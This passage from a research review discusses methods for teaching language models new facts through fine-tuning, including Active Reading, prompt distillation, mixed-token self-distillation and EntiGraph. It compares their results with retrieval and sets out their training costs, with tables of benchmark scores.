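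SimpleWikiQA is a weak test of whether a model can learn new facts, because Llama's pre-training almost certainly included the Wikipedia articles. Some of the gain may come from better recall of facts the model had already stored. The articles about 2023 that Jiang and colleagues used are a better test, since most of the information in them was probably new to Llama 2.

### What happens as the collection grows

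Active Reading became less effective when Lin and colleagues added other Wikipedia articles to the training set. Accuracy on SimpleWikiQA fell substantially with 4 times as many articles and fell further with 16 times as many, though even the larger set was under 2% of Wikipedia. In a later experiment, the wrong answers were often plausible. When asked who won a particular engineering award in 2010, one model named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. This looks like the interference between similar facts that Kaplan and colleagues described.

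Lin and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by raising the learning rate 30-fold and mixing in a much larger amount of general pre-training text. In the largest of these runs, the target documents made up only 2.5% of the training data, but the model trained on them for as many steps as before. They don't know why general text helps a model learn specific facts.

They then applied the method to all 6 million Wikipedia articles, generating a trillion tokens. They trained for four passes over these tokens and an equal amount of general text, or 8 trillion tokens in total. That is more than the 5.5 trillion tokens used to pre-train Olmo 3 32B, so the training was closer in scale to pre-training than to fine-tuning.

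The resulting model, WikiExpert, scored 23.5 on SimpleQA, the larger set from which SimpleWikiQA comes, compared with 7.3 for Llama. DeepSeek-V3, with over 80 times as many parameters, scored 24.9. WikiExpert improved much less on more ordinary factual questions, from 29.0 to 31.2 on Natural Questions and from 64.3 to 68.5 on TriviaQA. Its general knowledge and reading scores changed little, but it got worse at school mathematics (54.4 to 48.6) and programming (48.0 to 39.4), even though half of its training data was general text.

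### Learning from a copy that can see the document

A model can also learn from a copy of itself that has the document in its prompt. Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, call this prompt distillation. The model writes questions about a document and answers them with the document in view. A LoRA adapter then trains the model to give the same answer probabilities when it sees only the question:

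L = (1/N) Σᵢ KL( p(· | document, question, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) ‖ q(· | question, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) )

Here a₁, …, aₙ are the N tokens of the answer, p is the original model and q is the model with the adapter. The KL term is zero wherever the document makes no difference to the next token, so the loss does not push the model to change there. Both copies also start out answering in the same way, so nearly all of the loss comes from the facts. Zuo and colleagues had found that a model stores less when it trains with the passage in its prompt. Prompt distillation avoids this because the copy being trained never gets the passage.

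Kujanpää and colleagues tested the method on Wikipedia articles, newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, with about 200 documents and 1,000 test questions for each source. They generated 30 training questions per test question. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, averaged over the four sources. MMLU-Pro, a general exam, measures the effect on existing abilities.

| Method | Questions about the documents | MMLU-Pro |
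|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.6 | 38.3 |
| Next-token training on the documents | 46.5 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on generated questions | 80.7 | 31.9 |
| Prompt distillation | 88.4 | 34.0 |
| Prompt distillation plus general instruction data | 87.8 | 37.2 |
| The same, with 200 questions per test question | 90.5 | 37.9 |
| No training, with retrieval | 89.2 | – |

The result for ordinary fine-tuning may be the most relevant to instruction tuning. Training on question-answer pairs with the usual loss raised the score by 45 points, so neither the loss nor the format prevents a model from learning facts. The difference is that ordinary instruction datasets don't ask about the same document dozens of times. However, Kujanpää and colleagues didn't check whether the training questions they generated overlapped with the test questions, so some may have been very similar.

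Prompt distillation with 30 questions per test question performed about as well as ordinary fine-tuning with 200. Distillation also did less damage to the model's other abilities. Adding general instruction data, with a loss that kept the model's responses close to the original ones, prevented most of the remaining damage.

The model could also use the facts to answer harder questions. On HotpotQA, where a question usually requires facts from two paragraphs, Llama's accuracy rose from 53.0% to 73.7% after prompt distillation and to 68.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Every training question was about a single paragraph, so the model had to combine the facts itself. But it could already answer over half of the questions before training, so many of the facts weren't new to it.

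*MIXSD* (2026) aims mainly to protect existing abilities. It builds the text of each training response one token at a time, drawing the next token from one of two versions of the prompt:

- with probability 1 − λ, from the original model with the correct answer in its prompt
- with probability λ, from the original model with only the question

The model then trains on the resulting text with the ordinary loss. This text usually contains the correct answer, but in words the model was already likely to use. In ordinary fine-tuning on new facts, the original model gave 27% to 42% of the target tokens a probability below about 1 in 3,000. With λ = 0.3, only 4% to 8% of target tokens were that unlikely.

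The table shows recall of invented facts and average scores on five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge for two Qwen3 models.

| Training | 1.7B, new facts | 1.7B, other abilities | 8B, new facts | 8B, other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56.5 | 0 | 72.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99 | 14.3 | 100 | 46.1 |
| Mixed tokens, λ = 0.3 | 100 | 39.9 | 99 | 70.0 |
| Mixed tokens, λ = 0.5 | 97 | 40.3 | 97 | 72.4 |
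| Mixed tokens, λ = 0.7 | 71 | 36.1 | 73 | 70.8 |

The larger model learned nearly all the facts with almost no loss of ability, but the smaller one still lost a lot of ability. After ordinary fine-tuning on a larger set of invented facts, about half of the smaller model's wrong answers on MMLU contained unrelated names from the training data.

Teaching a narrow skill caused similar forgetting, so the problem is not specific to learning facts. After training on seven invented operations on digits, Qwen3 8B applied them correctly to new numbers 86.9% of the time, but its accuracy on simple operations outside the training set fell from 65.4% to 2.4%. With mixed tokens at λ = 0.3, it scored 89.1% on the trained operations and 28.6% on the others.

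The recall scores in *MIXSD* are for facts from the training questions, so they show that the model memorised those facts but not that it could use them in new ways. The documents and HotpotQA are therefore stronger evidence for prompt distillation.

### Comparisons with retrieval

Yang and colleagues report that EntiGraph gives over 80% of the improvement that retrieval does, with 56.2% accuracy against 60.4% for retrieval. The search system found the right article for 99.6% of the questions, so the base model's errors with retrieval must have come mostly from reading the text. GPT-4 answered 86.1% correctly with the whole article in its prompt.

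The same applies to Active Reading. On SimpleWikiQA, it matched the Llama base model with the document in its prompt, but trailed the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama, which scored 90.6 with the documents. It was also well behind on the full FinanceBench, which includes questions that require reasoning. It scored 26.8 there, against 44.4 for the 8-billion-parameter base model with the documents.

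Prompt distillation was compared more fairly, because the retrieval system used an instruction-tuned model of the same size. On average, distillation scored within a point of retrieval, and the version with 200 questions did slightly better. On HotpotQA, however, retrieval still led by 79.5% to 73.7%. *Synthetic Mixed Training* notes that recent studies found retrieval hard to beat, and says it aims to do so.

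Developers can combine training with retrieval. Adding retrieval to the EntiGraph model raised its accuracy to 62.6%, and prompt distillation with retrieval reached 82.1% on HotpotQA. Both results were better than retrieval with the untrained model. But fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to use facts in its prompt. After ordinary fine-tuning on invented facts, Qwen3 1.7B answered 9% of questions correctly with the relevant facts in its prompt, down from 100%. When fine-tuned with mixed tokens at λ = 0.5, it answered 79% correctly.

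### What each fact costs

In an ordinary instruction dataset, a fact may appear in a single response, which the model sees a few times. The redesigned data train the model on each fact far more.

| Method | Training material for each test question |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | one response, about four passes |
| Practice questions first (Llama 2 7B) | one article shared by about five questions, ten passes |
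| Prompt distillation (Llama 3 8B) | 30 question-answer pairs, about ten passes |
| EntiGraph | about 99,000 generated tokens, two passes |
| Active Reading | about 1.2 million generated words |

The first row uses SmolLM3's four passes, and the second leaves out the practice stage, which developers could reuse for later documents. If an ordinary response has 750 tokens, the average length of a LIMA example, four passes use 3,000 tokens. EntiGraph used about 66 times that many tokens per test question, and Active Reading used up to 900 times that many. These ratios overstate the tokens used per fact, because the documents contain many facts that the questions don't test.

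The EntiGraph model trained on 700 generated tokens for every token in the original books. That is similar to the hundreds of exposures per fact that Allen-Zhu and Li used in pre-training, so the method works partly by recreating the conditions in which models normally learn facts.

Training on the EntiGraph text took about 41 hours on eight processors, or roughly 330 processor-hours, and led to about 770 more correct answers. Prompt distillation took 24 hours on one processor per source and led to an average of about 530 more correct answers, though the questions were mostly simpler. Tuning the s1 reasoning model took about 7 processor-hours, even though it had four times as many parameters, and improved its answers to mathematics problems in general.

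Generating the training text adds to the cost. Yang and colleagues found that question-answer pairs raised accuracy quickly, but 28 million tokens of them cost over $5,000 because GPT-4 had to process a long article again for every few short pairs. Relational passages were much cheaper per token. The generated text can also contain errors. Yang and colleagues found none when they checked the text for a few books, but they expect more errors in text generated from difficult material such as research papers.

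### Whether the cost means that facts are hard

The Active Reading results strongly support the view that format and quantity explain the gap. Accuracy on SimpleWikiQA ranged from 15.9% to 66.3% depending on the training material, even though the facts and the number of training steps were the same. The difficulty of the facts can't explain that 50-point difference, and neither can the amount of text, since paraphrases did far worse than Active Reading with a similar number of words.

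These results also show that fine-tuning can add usable facts. The evidence still supports the view that facts are hard to add, because even with good data a model needs many varied presentations of each one, and the amount of training required grows with the number of facts. EntiGraph's logarithmic curve and Active Reading's difficulty with larger collections are both consistent with this view.

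The two views are therefore compatible. Better data greatly reduce the training each fact needs and make the fact easier to use, but learning one fact still doesn't teach the model another. Jiang and colleagues found that practice with 1,720 articles made Llama 2 better at learning from documents, and that practice on other subjects helped it learn about films. Learning from documents therefore generalised like a task, but the model still had to train on each new article to learn its facts.
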